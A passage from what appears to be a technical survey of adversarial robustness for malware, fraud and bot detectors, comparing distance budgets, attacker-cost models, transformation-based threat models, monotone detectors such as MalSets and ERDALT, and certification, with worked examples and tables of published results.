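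The Mahalanobis budget helped in practice. Erdemir and colleagues trained networks on 135 PDFRate features and tested them on PDFs altered by EvadeML. The network with standard training detected 11.1% of the altered files. Adversarial training raised this to 87.4% with a uniform L2 budget and 92.9% with a Mahalanobis budget based on benign files. Accuracy on unaltered files fell from 99.52% with standard training to 97.64% with the L2 budget and 97.83% with the Mahalanobis budget.

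Most of the improvement came from adversarial training. The Mahalanobis budget added a useful 5.5 points, cutting the share of missed files from 12.6% to 7.1%. The altered PDFs came ready-made from a public repository, so the attack had not adapted to the new detectors. A new attack might well get more files through.

For EMBER, they standardised the features and trained a four-layer network, altering 90% of the malicious training samples. They then tested it on 9,000 working Windows files with added bytes. The padding changed only the byte histogram, the byte-entropy histogram and the section features, and the mask confined the training attack to those three groups. The table shows the percentage of altered files each network detected. The standard network detected 73%.

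| Average L2 change in training | Uniform | Pearson weights | Mahalanobis, benign files | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82.7 | 85.3 | 85.4 | 85.3 |
| 6.7 | 86.3 | 88.2 | 89.0 | 92.0 |
| 18 | 90.2 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 94.8 |
| 25 | 88.4 | 89.7 | 89.0 | 95.8 |

At small budgets, all the non-uniform methods did about equally well. At large budgets, the statistical weights, which reflect how the features vary, were barely better than uniform training, while the mask, which reflects which features the attacker could change, did far better. The mask had an unfair advantage because Erdemir and colleagues built it from the same kind of attack they used in the test. They call it the best case for expert knowledge.

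The averages also don't show that adversarial training made one attack, padding files with zeros, more successful. The standard network missed 3.5% of the padded files, while the adversarially trained networks missed between 4.9% and 6.6% at the largest budget.

### Certificates for regions of different shapes

Erdemir and colleagues also computed certificates for 1,000 spam accounts. A certificate guarantees that no change within a given budget alters the detector's decision. For the detector trained with uniform perturbations, 34.7% of the accounts were certified under the uniform budget and 80.2% under the Mahalanobis budget. The detector was the same in both cases, so the increase came entirely from changing the budget.

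Comparing two detectors over the same region is much fairer. Mahalanobis training raised the certified share from 34.7% to 43.0% under the uniform budget, but only from 80.2% to 81.3% under the Mahalanobis budget.

The certified share of 76.8% for Pearson weights is oddly high. After normalisation no weight exceeds 1, so a weighted L2 budget of 0.3 allows every change that an ordinary L2 budget of 0.3 allows, and more, and a larger region is harder to certify. The weighted and unweighted certificates must have used different norms or different scales.

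*ANCER* (Eiras, Alfarra and colleagues, 2021) proposes calling one certificate superior to another only if its region contains the other's. It also compares regions by volume, which can mislead. An ellipse with half-widths of 0.1 and 10 has the same area as a circle of radius 1, but the largest circle that fits inside it has a radius of only 0.1. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) likewise treats the radius as the guarantee in the worst direction and volume as an additional measure. In malware detection, the wide direction may correspond to a feature the attacker cannot change, in which case the extra volume adds no protection.

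### A plausibility threshold for mixed features

Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, handle mixed features more directly. Their tool, AURORA, adds the scaled Euclidean distance over the numerical features to the Hamming distance over the one-hot columns. It then compares the total with a threshold:

$$T = 2C + \sum_{j} \big|\text{median}(X_j)\big|,$$

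where $C$ is the number of categorical features and the sum covers the numerical ones. The 2 is the Hamming distance of one category swap. An attack result within the threshold counts in full. If the distance exceeds $T$ by $x$, the result counts with weight

$$w = \begin{cases} 1 - 0.9\,x/T & \text{if } 0 < x \le T, \\[4pt] \dfrac{T}{20\,(x - T/2)} & \text{if } x > T. \end{cases}$$

Here is the formula applied to a dataset of three programs:

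| Program | Machine type | Imports | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 32-bit Intel | 12 | 30 KB |
| B | 64-bit Intel | 41 | 80 KB |
| C | 64-bit Intel | 150 | 900 KB |

The medians are 41 imports and 80 KB, and there is one categorical feature. Without scaling, the threshold is $2 + 41 + 80 = 123$. Recording size in megabytes lowers the threshold to $2 + 41 + 0.08 = 43.08$. Suppose an attack adds 100 imports and changes nothing else.

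| Units | Threshold | Distance | Weight of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw, size in KB | 123 | 100 | 100% |
| Raw, size in MB | 43.08 | 100 | 6% |
| Min-max scaled | 2.27 | 0.72 | 100% |
| Standardised | 3.09 | 1.68 | 100% |

Recording file size in megabytes almost eliminates an attack that doesn't change file size. Silva and colleagues scale the numerical features, which removes this problem, but the threshold still depends on where each feature's zero lies. For example, counting a PDF's creation time from 2000 instead of 1970 lowers the median by about 947 million seconds without changing the distance between any two files.

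The term $2C$ equals the distance for swapping every category at once, so no valid change to the categories alone can exceed the threshold. If a DREBIN-style detector has 10,000 indicators and the evaluator encodes each one as a two-value category, the threshold is 20,000, and an attack that flips every indicator still counts in full.

AURORA also adds a penalty to the distance for each invalid category, such as one with two active values. Silva and colleagues describe the penalty as applying only when the distance already exceeds the threshold. Erasing a program's machine type changes one column, for a distance of 1, so the resulting vector would not be penalized even though it is impossible.

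The case study used a boosted-tree detector of network intrusions, with two numerical and two categorical features and a threshold of about 4.03. An attack designed for images changed 81.8% of predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 in some category columns. The adjustment reduced its success rate to 0.12%. A version that restored valid categories changed 42.9% of predictions, and the adjustment did not reduce that rate.

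The adjustment identifies wildly invalid results, but it also gives the detector a higher robustness score because of them. AURORA's worst-case robustness score was 13 out of 100 with attacks suited to tabular data and 73 with the unsuitable ones. Silva and colleagues warn that the higher score reflects a bad test rather than a robust model. An evaluator who sees such a gap should discard the invalid attack and rely on a valid one.

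### Replacing distance with cost

Statistical weights and plausibility thresholds both describe the data, while Kireev and colleagues start from the attacker's expenses. They note that early work on adversarial machine learning did the same, and that researchers largely switched to Lp distances once their attention moved to images.

Their cost-bounded attacker looks for any feasible vector $x'$ that changes the label and satisfies $c(x, x') \le \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ can now be an amount of money. The total cost is the sum of the costs for each feature. A category can have a fixed price for each swap, while a numerical feature can have one price for an increase and another for a decrease:

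$$c_j(x_j, x_j') = c_j^{-}\,[x_j - x_j']^{+} + c_j^{+}\,[x_j' - x_j]^{+}.$$

Here $[t]^+$ is $t$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two terms applies. This removes the symmetry that every Lp norm has. Benchmarks have been slow to adopt this asymmetry, and *FraudBench* (2026) lists asymmetric attacker capability among the factors that existing tabular benchmarks do not organise their evaluations around.

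A utility-bounded attacker also considers what a successful attack earns. If the gain is $g(x)$, the utility is the gain minus the cost, and the attacker goes ahead only if this is at least some margin $\tau$. When the attack cannot change the gain, the condition becomes

$$c(x, x') \le g(x) - \tau,$$

so every sample has its own budget. With a margin of $50, a $200 fraud justifies spending up to $150, and a $2,000 fraud justifies spending up to $1,950.

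Kireev and colleagues search a graph for attacks. Each node is a feasible feature vector, each edge changes one feature, and the edge's length is the cost of that change. At each step, the search takes the edge that moves the detector's score furthest toward the target label per dollar. Continuous features move on a grid, so the search can miss an attack between grid points. The search works on decision trees as well as neural networks.

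### When adding is cheap and removing is expensive

Suppose a detector gives a malicious program a score of 1.0 and labels a program benign if its score is below 0. The program lacks 20 functions that are common in benign software, and adding any one of them lowers the score by 0.1. It also uses two suspicious functions, and removing either one lowers the score by 0.6. Adding a function that the program never calls costs the attacker $1. Removing a suspicious function costs $50, because someone has to rewrite the malicious code to work without it.

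| Edits | Final score | L1 distance | Cost | Profit if the program earns $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove both suspicious functions | −0.2 | 2 | $100 | −$40 |
| Remove one and add five common functions | −0.1 | 6 | $55 | $5 |
| Add 11 common functions | −0.1 | 11 | $11 | $49 |

An L1 budget of 5 permits only the first option, which loses money, and rules out the one an attacker would choose. A cost budget of $20 rules out the first option and permits the one an attacker would choose. Giving each feature a fixed weight would not fully solve the problem, because the same function may be cheap to add to one program and expensive to remove from another that depends on it. Adding and removing it therefore need separate prices.

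The graph search would find the cheap attack. Adding a function lowers the score by 0.1 per dollar, while removing one lowers it by only 0.012, so the search keeps adding functions until it succeeds. The search does not always find the cheapest attack. If the attacker could add only three common functions, it would add all three and then remove both suspicious ones for a total of $103, although the two removals alone would succeed for $100.

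Utility determines which programs are worth this effort. An attacker who expects to earn $60 from a program and requires a margin of $10 can spend at most $50, which leaves only the third option. If the program were worth $500, all three would be profitable.

### What cost-aware attacks and defences achieved

Kireev and colleagues tested these ideas on fraud, loan and bot-detection data, not malware. For payment fraud, they let the attacker change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the payment card type for $20, a price taken from darknet markets. A successful attack gained the value of the transaction. Against a neural network, nearly every attack succeeded, with an average profit of $125. The search found attacks on that network that cost on average 3% more than the cheapest possible ones. Across all models, the median attack cost no more than the minimum, but a few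 cost more than 100 times as much.

As a defence, they trained networks against attackers with a given cost budget or profit margin. Running the graph search during training would have taken too long, so they relaxed the features and used PGD inside a weighted L1 ball whose weights differ for increases and decreases. They chose the relaxed costs so that the ball contains every real attack within budget. It also contains fractional vectors, so cost-aware training still has the problems of relaxation.

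Cost-bounded training worked when the attacker's budget was no larger than the defender had assumed. It did little against profit-seeking attackers on the loan data, and in one case attackers earned more after training than before. Utility-bounded training worked better against these attackers, cutting their success rate by 40% with no loss of accuracy even when it allowed them a profit margin of $1 million. Unlike a uniform cost budget, which protects small and large loans equally, a utility budget concentrates protection where the attacker has the most to gain.

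They also included a baseline model that ignores every feature the attacker can change, which more malware studies should do. On the bot data, this baseline was 77.3% accurate, compared with 77.5% for the full model, so there was no reason to use a more elaborate defence. Ignoring those features lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 68.5% on the fraud data and from 68.0% to 55.6% on the loan data, which left some room for adversarial training to do better.

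### Cost limits inside decision trees

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, build attacker costs into tree training. They note that removal is sometimes the cheaper direction in malware, since stripping a signature from a file is easier than adding one from Microsoft. For each feature and each direction, an expert chooses one of four cost levels: negligible, low, medium or high. Each level permits a different amount of change, so feature $j$ can move anywhere in the interval

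$$[x_j - l_j,\; x_j + h_j].$$

Ordinary tree training tries many thresholds and keeps the one that best separates the classes. The cost-aware version keeps the one that best separates them under attack. Suppose the attacker can add 30 imports but remove only 2, and the proposed threshold is 50. Any training file with between 20 and 52 imports could end up on either side. The algorithm assigns each of these files in turn to whichever side makes the split worse, then scores the threshold on the resulting split.

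The intervals apply to each feature separately, so in training the attacker can use the full range of every interval at once. Kireev and colleagues criticise such limits because they don't capture the total cost of an attack. Chen and colleagues measure total cost in their evaluation by using an exact solver to find the lowest-cost evasion for each sample. They tested 19 sets of intervals on a detector of spam links on Twitter, with 25 features and about 423,000 tweets. In the table, evasion cost is a weighted sum of feature changes, with higher weights for changes that are harder to make.

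| Training method | Accuracy | False positive rate | Average evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.010 |
| Cost-aware, up to 8% of the feature's maximum | 98.24% | 2.05% | 0.099 |
| Cost-aware, up to 12% | 96.54% | 4.09% | 0.106 |
| Cost-aware, up to 32% | 93.85% | 9.62% | 0.034 |
| Cost-aware, up to 9%, medium and high costs merged | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.104 |
| L-infinity budget of 0.03 | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.080 |
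| L-infinity budget of 0.1 | 91.89% | 11.96% | 0.156 |

Cost-aware training raised the attacker's evasion cost to 10.6 times its level under ordinary training. The 8% model looks like the better choice because it has nearly the same evasion cost with half the false positives.

The detector trained with the largest L-infinity budget had the highest evasion cost. It and another L-infinity model, trained with a budget of 0.05, beat all 19 cost-aware models on every cost measure that Chen and colleagues used. But the largest-budget detector wrongly flagged 12% of benign tweets, which would make it useless in most deployments. Cost-aware training therefore offered a better trade-off between robustness and false positives, though not the greatest robustness.

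Even that advantage may not come entirely from the costs, because the L-infinity models used an older training algorithm. When both algorithms trained for L-infinity robustness on four other datasets, the newer one increased the average distance needed for evasion by a factor of 1.25. The merged-cost model outperforms the 0.03 model by a factor of about 1.3 on the table's cost measure, so the better algorithm could account for much of the difference.

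### Can a defender estimate the costs?

One objection is that nobody knows what these edits cost a malware author. A stolen payment card has a market price, but it is much harder to price the removal of one import from a working program. The cost also depends on the attacker's tools. If software that automates the removal costs $5,000 to develop and its author uses it on 10,000 files, the cost is $0.50 per file. Kireev and colleagues acknowledge that their defences rely on strong assumptions about the attacker's objective, costs, budget and gains.

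In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) object that attacker costs set by hand do not carry over from one domain to another. They instead measure effort automatically, by combining the number of changed features with the largest standardised change. This avoids guesswork but brings back the problems of a distance measure. For the program with two suspicious functions, it counts two removals as fewer changes than 11 additions, although the removals have nine times the attacker cost.

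Kireev and colleagues reply that a defender needs only a lower bound on each price. Suppose removing a function costs $50 but the defender assumes it costs $15. An attacker with a $40 budget could then make two removals at the assumed price but none at the real one. Every attack that is affordable at the real prices is also affordable at the assumed prices, so a detector that withstands all attacks within budget at the assumed prices also withstands the real attacker.

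This reply is sound under three conditions. The defender also needs an upper bound on the attacker's budget or, for a utility-bounded attacker, on the possible gain. The lower bound has to remain valid when new tools appear, which favours very low prices for anything that software could automate. The detector also has to withstand every attack within the enlarged budget, which training for a larger region does not guarantee. In the Twitter results, raising the limit from 12% to 32% reduced the evasion cost by two thirds and more than doubled the false positive rate. On the fraud data, cost-bounded training with a budget of $30 lost so much accuracy that ignoring the changeable features was preferable.

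Malware features also make it easy to overestimate a cost. Kireev and colleagues added up the cost of each change, but they avoided dependent features. In EMBER, adding one imported function changes the import count, a hashed bin and possibly the file size. If all three change and each is priced at $1, the sum is $3 for an edit that costs $1, so the sum is not a lower bound on the attacker's cost. The largest individual price is a safer estimate. If each price is the least an attacker could pay to change that feature by any means, no combination of edits that makes all the changes can cost less than the largest price.

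## Defining the attacker by permitted program changes

Rating how hard it is to change each feature separately is awkward when a single edit changes several of them. A threat model can instead list the edits an attacker may make to the file, however far those edits move the feature vector.

### Four requirements for an attack on real files

Pierazzi and colleagues write an edit as a function $T$ that turns a file $z$ into another file $T(z)$. Several edits in a row also count as one $T$. The attacker succeeds if the detector labels $\varphi(T(z))$ benign and $T$ meets four requirements:

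- It uses only available transformations, a set $\mathcal{T}$ that the threat model states in advance. The set might include adding content but not removing it.
- It preserves the program's semantics, meaning what the program does. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs behave the same way, so the threat model names a suite of tests on which both versions have to give the same results.
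- It is robust to preprocessing. If $A$ is a cleaning step that the defender runs before extracting features, then $A(T(z)) = T(z)$, so the cleaning doesn't undo the edit.
- It leaves the file plausible to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually takes human judgement.

It is easy to forget that an attacker's changes must survive preprocessing. The attack by Grosse and colleagues on DREBIN added entries to an app's manifest, and Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender could detect and delete permissions that no code uses. A plausibility requirement is harder to justify as a general rule, because plausibility matters only if somebody looks at the file. Requiring it when evaluating a fully automatic detector may exclude attacks that would work.

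Pierazzi and colleagues tested the framework on about 170,000 Android apps. Their attacker could only add working pieces of code taken from benign apps, and each piece turned on a group of DREBIN indicators. No piece could add more than one new permission or any permission that Android lists as dangerous. The attack evaded DREBIN's linear model every time, not counting apps on which the editing software crashed. Most edits took less than 100 seconds. The check on behaviour was fairly light. The added code never runs, and the altered apps installed and started on an emulator.

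The attack also evaded Sec-SVM every time. Sec-SVM is a version of the linear model that spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features (over 50 on average). This makes it a stronger detector by any Lp measure, but the apps that evaded it were about as large and complex as those that evaded the ordinary model. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting feature changes overestimates the robustness of Sec-SVM.

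### What a transformation budget counts

A threat model of this kind can still have a budget, but in units of what the attacker does:

- Edits or added components. Herzog and colleagues allow up to 100 added pieces of code per app.
- Parts of the file affected. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) counts the subtrees, or branches, of a PDF's object structure in which the attacker makes changes, up to a maximum of 42.
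- File growth, in bytes or as a share of the original size.
- Queries, the number of times the attacker may submit a file and see the detector's response. This limits what the attacker can learn, not how much the file may change.

Permitted program changes don't convert neatly into a distance. Suppose an added component contains five strings that DREBIN records. An app that already has two of them gains three features, and an app that has all five gains none. Adding a component with string set $o$, including any side-effect features, to an app with string set $S$ produces the union $S \cup o$. The same edit therefore has an L0 size anywhere from 0 to 5, depending on the app. In an EMBER vector, adding one section can change the file size, the section count, several hashed bins and the shares of all 256 byte values.

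The permitted edits also differ by feature. *How to Train your Antivirus* (Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) studies a detector whose input is reports of what a program did in a sandbox, an isolated machine for running suspicious files. The reports have 13 categories, such as files read, registry keys written and library functions loaded. The attacker may add entries in every category and replace them in every category except library functions. The attacker may not remove entries, since that would generally require rewriting the source code.

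They define robustness relative to a set of permitted edits. A detector is $p$-robust if the best possible attacker with those edits succeeds with probability $1-p$. They trained an attacking program by trial and error, retrained the detector on the evasions the attacker found, and repeated the process. The attack's success rate fell from nearly 100% to nearly 0% within several rounds. A trained attacker may not be the best possible one, so the final rate gives an estimate of robustness but doesn't prove it. Running every altered program in the sandbox would have taken about seven years, so they edited the sandbox reports directly, which took about 45 hours. They relied on their own analysis that a real program could produce each edited report.

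### Why a monotone detector needs no budget

Suppose the attacker can only add content, and suppose that adding content never lowers any entry of the feature vector. Write $x \le x'$ if no entry of $x'$ is smaller than the same entry of $x$. A detector is monotone if its malware score $s$ follows the same order:

$$x \le x' \;\Rightarrow\; s(x) \le s(x').$$

Start with a file $z_0$ whose score is at or above the threshold $\tau$, so the detector labels it malicious. After $n$ additions the file is $z_n$, and

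$$\varphi(z_0) \le \varphi(z_1) \le \dots \le \varphi(z_n) \;\Rightarrow\; s(\varphi(z_n)) \ge s(\varphi(z_0)) \ge \tau.$$

The detector still labels the file malicious however many additions the attacker makes, so the threat model needs no $\epsilon$. The argument also uses only the first of the four requirements, the set of available transformations. Nobody has to test whether an addition breaks the program or looks absurd to an analyst, because such additions can't lower the score either.

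*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) proves that monotone detectors are robust to any set of permitted edits that never lower a feature. It also argues the converse, that every robust detector is a monotone detector on suitably transformed features. The proof of the converse assumes that permitted edits never lower a robust detector's score, which is more than robustness requires. With a threshold of 0.5, a score can drop from 0.9 to 0.8 without changing the label. The converse does hold for the label, because if 1 means malicious and 0 means benign, a detector is robust exactly when no permitted edit can turn a 1 into a 0.

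Monotone detectors also suit logs that grow while a program runs. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, new log lines can only raise the probability that the program is malicious, so the detector never withdraws an alarm it raised earlier in the run.

### Which entries can only rise

The proof requires both the feature extractor and the model to be monotone, but extractors that produce mixed vectors often aren't. For example, an attacker could add one 60-kilobyte section and eight imports to a 100-kilobyte program with four sections and 40 imported functions, without changing anything else.

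| Entry | Before | After | Can adding content lower it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imports a particular function | 1 | 1 | No |
| Imported functions | 40 | 48 | No |
| File size in kilobytes | 100 | 160 | No |
| Has no trusted signature | 1 | 1 | No |
| Signed hashed bin for imports | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| Imports per kilobyte | 0.40 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Mean entropy of the sections | 6.0 | 5.0 | Yes |

Suppose a detector adds 2 points for the particular function and 5 times the number of imports per kilobyte, subtracts 3.6, and labels the file malicious if the total is at least 0. Both weights are positive, so the model is monotone. The program scores $2 + 2 - 3.6 = 0.4$ before the edit and $2 + 1.5 - 3.6 = -0.1$ after it. Adding content lowered the ratio, so the attacker evaded a monotone model. If the detector instead gives 0.05 points per import, the same edit raises the score from 0.4 to 0.8.

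Many entries have a usable substitute. Byte counts can replace the normalised byte histogram, whose shares can fall when a file grows. An unsigned count of names can replace a signed hashed bin. Entropy needs a little more work. If a file has $n$ bytes, of which $c_j$ have value $j$, multiplying the entropy $H$ by the length gives

$$nH = n\log_2 n - \sum_j c_j \log_2 c_j.$$

The slope of this total in each $c_j$ is $\log_2(n/c_j)$, which is never negative, so appending bytes can't reduce the total. In the earlier example of appending 100,000 zero bytes, entropy fell from 7.12 to 4.17 bits per byte, but the total rose from about 712,000 to 834,000 bits. This is presumably why Gimenez and colleagues use the total entropy of a section as one of their features.

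Standardisation and min-max scaling preserve the guarantee because they keep each feature's values in the same order. Scaling each file's vector to length 1 breaks it, because increasing one entry shrinks the others. An extractor that keeps only a fixed number of strings would also break the guarantee if added strings could push out the original ones.

Gimenez and colleagues ran eight attacks on 200 detected malware files, with a limit of 60 seconds per attack. On EMBER features, a monotone neural network withstood the attacks on 71.5% of files, compared with 82.0% for an ordinary network. Monotone boosted trees withstood them on 73.5%, compared with 75.0% for ordinary boosted trees. The researchers then chose 40 features that are hard to reduce without the source code, such as the number of sections and the number of imported functions. With these features, both monotone models withstood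 every attack.

The monotone network was worse at detecting malware, though. Gimenez and colleagues measured detection with AUC, the probability that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one. On the 40 features, the monotone network reached 69.0% and an ordinary network 89.9%. The ordinary network also withstood every attack in the test, but its robustness is unproven, and a longer or cleverer search might find an attack that works.

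### The cost in detection

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to 1.1 million Windows programs in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. They sorted yes/no features by how easily an attacker could change them. A feature is unusable if an attacker can easily change it in both directions. If only one direction is easy, the detector can use the feature, coded so that the easy change raises its value.

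This allowed them to recode some features. Because a trusted signature is easier to strip than to add, their feature is 1 when the signature is missing. They turned counts of file operations into indicators for "at least 2", "at least 4", "at least 8" and so on. A range such as "8 to 16" would not have worked, because one more operation could switch it off. They also merged the features for different packers, which are tools that hide a program's contents, into a single indicator of whether the program uses any packer, so switching packers does not change it. About 100,000 of the original 200,000 features remained.

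Incer and colleagues trained boosted trees on past scans and tested them on the scans that came next, at five dates. On average, the ordinary detector caught 74.6% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.9%, while the monotone one caught 61.9% at 1.0%. Later papers cite this difference as a loss of roughly 13%, meaning percentage points. The loss ranged from about 8 points in July 2013 to 20 in June 2014. It reflects both the monotone detector's restricted model and its smaller feature set, which was half the size of the ordinary detector's.

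A defender can recover most of the loss by running both the monotone and the ordinary detector and flagging a file if either one does. One such combination caught 73% of malware at a false positive rate of 1.1%. The monotone detector accounted for 56 of those percentage points, and an attacker can't reduce that figure by making additions. An attacker could still eliminate the other 17 points by evading the ordinary detector. Combining the two seems sensible for a defender who expects some attackers to adapt and many not to.

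The guarantee depends on sorting the features correctly. Incer and colleagues dropped the names of mutexes, the locks programs use to coordinate, because malware authors can easily change those names. They kept indicators for the paths of files that a program reads or writes, reasoning that a file access is hard to eliminate. However, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues list file paths among the entries an attacker can replace. If they are right, an attacker could turn off one of these indicators by changing a path, and the proof would no longer cover that attacker.

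The insertion property in *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* is weaker than full monotonicity because it protects only malicious PDFs, even when it covers additions in all 42 subtrees. Full monotonicity also makes benign files look more suspicious as they gain features. The insertion property therefore leaves the model more freedom, but training has to establish it, whereas a monotone architecture has it automatically.

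### MalSets

The most detailed recent test is of MalSets, an Android detector that Herzog and colleagues built. They start from the way ordinary detectors combine evidence. Given a DREBIN vector, the first layer of a neural network computes

$$W\mathbf{x} = \sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{w}_s,$$

where $\mathbf{w}_s$ is the column of weights for string $s$. A linear model does the same with one number per string. Both add up the evidence, and added strings with negative weights can cancel it. If a suspicious string contributes 3 to one output of the layer and each added benign string contributes −0.5, seven additions bring the output from 3 to −0.5.

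MalSets takes the maximum instead. A text-embedding model turns each string into a list of numbers, and a small network converts that list into 200 outputs, $h_1(s), \dots, h_{200}(s)$. The detector then keeps the largest value of each output over all the strings in the app:

$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} h_j(s).$$

Adding a set of strings $o$ gives $r_j(S \cup o) = \max\{r_j(S), r_j(o)\}$, which is at least $r_j(S)$, so no addition can lower the value below the 3 that the suspicious string produced.

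Taking the maximum doesn't by itself stop an attacker from lowering the score by adding strings. Suppose the network gives two outputs per string, (3, 0) for the suspicious string and (0, 2) for a benign one. Adding the benign string changes the app's values from (3, 0) to (3, 2). If the final layer has weights 1 and −2, the score falls from 3 to −1. MalSets therefore requires every weight in the final layer, the "monotone head", to be non-negative. With weights 1 and 0.1, the score rises from 3 to 3.2. The small network that processes each string can have weights of any sign because it handles each string separately, so an added string never changes the outputs for the others.

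A sum would also give the guarantee if the small network's outputs were never negative, as in MalSets. Herzog and colleagues tried a sum and found slightly worse detection, probably because many weak signals can add up to look like a strong one.

The text-embedding model lets MalSets use strings that never appeared in training, which make up 85% of the distinct strings in the test period of Hypercube, the study's dataset. Hypercube has 224,965 Google Play apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malware. Herzog and colleagues trained on 2021, tuned the settings on the first half of 2022 and tested on the next 30 months. Each month they updated every detector with the correct labels for 400 apps, in most cases those with its least certain predictions.

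Five attackers could each add up to 100 pieces of benign code per app. The table gives their average success rate against the 13 detectors without a monotone guarantee.

| Attacker | How it chooses additions | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Blind random | At random, knowing nothing about the features | 62.3% |
| Informed random | At random among additions that give the app a new feature | 82.8% |
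| AdvDroidZero | By a search guided by the detector's scores | 61.3% |
| EvadeDroid | At random, keeping additions that lower the score | 89.5% |
| APG | By full knowledge of the model, taking the best addition each time | 96.4% |

None of the five evaded MalSets or the other monotone detectors. The proof implies this, so the zeros mainly confirm that the code matches the mathematics. For the other detectors, the evasion rates may be somewhat too high, because Herzog and colleagues applied each addition's recorded feature changes instead of rebuilding apps with up to 100 additions.

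The next table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. The second column shows APG attacks on detectors trained only on unaltered apps. In the third column, the altered apps also enter the monthly updates. In the last column, the attacker keeps adding code until the app is also unlikely to be among the 400 that receive labels.

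| Detector | No attack | APG | APG, altered apps in updates | Attacker also avoids labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 | 38.4 |
| MalSets without the monotone head | 48.1 | 2.3 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| DRMD (reinforcement learning) | 43.6 | 0.0 | 32.3 | 34.1 |
| Random forest | 38.3 | 0.0 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| DeepDrebin (network of Grosse and colleagues) | 37.5 | 0.0 | 17.4 | 17.7 |
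| RAMDA (network with an autoencoder) | 36.3 | 15.2 | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| DREBIN | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Monotone boosted trees | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 | 23.9 |

MalSets is much better than earlier monotone designs, and without an attack it roughly matches a random forest. But the monotone head lowers the F1 score by 9.7 points, or a fifth. Whether the head is worth using depends on how the operator updates the detector. If analysts label altered apps every month, the version without the head recovers to 36.7 under attack, within two points of MalSets, and scores nearly ten points higher than MalSets when there is no attack. The monotone head's guarantee is far more useful if attackers also avoid labelling or if updates come too late.

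All of these scores are low. They come from apps in one store, labelled as malware if two antivirus products flagged them, so the ranking could be different with another store or labelling rule.

### Attacks and evidence outside the guarantee

A monotone detector can't lower a program's score for containing harmless content. A benign app that contains every feature of a malicious one, plus others, must therefore score at least as high. Herzog and colleagues report that this overlap affects 32% of malware when the detector uses only 10,000 selected strings, and 3% when it uses all strings. A monotone detector can still use benign evidence that attackers can't add. In the detector of Incer and colleagues, for example, a missing trusted signature can raise the score.

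Microsoft notes in its explanation of monotonic models that an attacker would have to remove malicious features to evade a monotonic detector. Obfuscation can have the same effect on the feature vector as removal, because it hides strings from the extractor and turns their indicators off. Herzog and colleagues exclude both from their threat model. They say that monotonicity makes MalSets robust to the removal of benign features, but monotonicity alone implies only that removing a feature can't raise the score. Deleting a harmless-looking string can still lower the score if that string supplies the largest value of some output.

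Replacement is partly fixable. Suppose an attacker can swap one library function for an equivalent one, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. Neither count is safe by itself, but their sum doesn't change. Gimenez and colleagues built a detector called ERDALT that learns such combinations from examples of attacks. Its first layer is a linear map $L$, trained so that $L(\delta) \ge 0$ for every observed feature change $\delta$, and the layers above it are monotone. If a sequence of edits causes changes $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_n$, then

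$$L(\varphi(z_n)) - L(\varphi(z_0)) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\delta_i) \ge 0,$$

so the score can't fall. This is a proof only if the training examples include every change the attacker can cause and the layer meets the condition for all of them. With 1,033 examples on EMBER features, ERDALT withstood the attacks on 96.0% of files and reached an AUC of 93.0%. An ordinary network managed 82.0% and 91.6%.

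The guarantee also covers only files that the detector already catches. The monotone detector of Incer and colleagues missed an average of 38% of malware before anyone tried to evade it. A malware author could also begin with a benign app and add only the smallest working piece of malicious code, leaving out features that made the original program detectable. The result must score at least as high as the benign app did, but it may still go undetected if that score was low. Pierazzi and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it.

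## Certifying separate discrete and continuous budgets

The monotone detectors that Gimenez and colleagues studied need no budget, but their guarantee covers only edits that never lower a feature. A certificate against changes in both directions usually limits how large the changes can be. For mixed features, that limit can have two parts. The attacker may change at most $d$ discrete fields and may move the continuous features by at most $\epsilon$ in L2. With $x_1$ for the discrete part of the vector and $x_2$ for the continuous part, the altered vector has to satisfy

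$$\#\{i : x'_{1,i} \neq x_{1,i}\} \le d \quad \text{and} \quad \|x_2' - x_2\|_2 \le \epsilon.$$

With separate budgets, there is no need to decide how many kilobytes equal one flipped indicator. A category swap also counts as one change, however many one-hot columns it affects.

### Why separate certificates do not combine

Suppose a detector gives a malicious file a score of 1.0 and labels a file benign if its score is below 0. The worst single flip and the worst continuous shift within $\epsilon$ each lower the score by 0.6.

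| Change | Final score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| One flip | 0.4 | Malicious |
| One continuous shift | 0.4 | Malicious |
| Both | −0.2 | Benign |

A certificate for one flip and a certificate for the shift would each be correct, but an attacker who can make both changes evades the detector.

If the detector adds up its features, the defender can add the two worst losses and see that their sum, 1.2, exceeds the margin. Adding the losses doesn't work when features interact. For example, a detector might subtract 1.2 from the score only if a file has a signature and its entropy is below 5. Adding the signature or lowering the entropy alone then leaves the score unchanged, but doing both evades the detector.

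### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing can produce a certificate for almost any detector by adding noise to the input and taking a vote:

1. Make many copies of the feature vector and add random noise to each.
2. Run the detector on every copy.
3. Use the majority label as the final decision.

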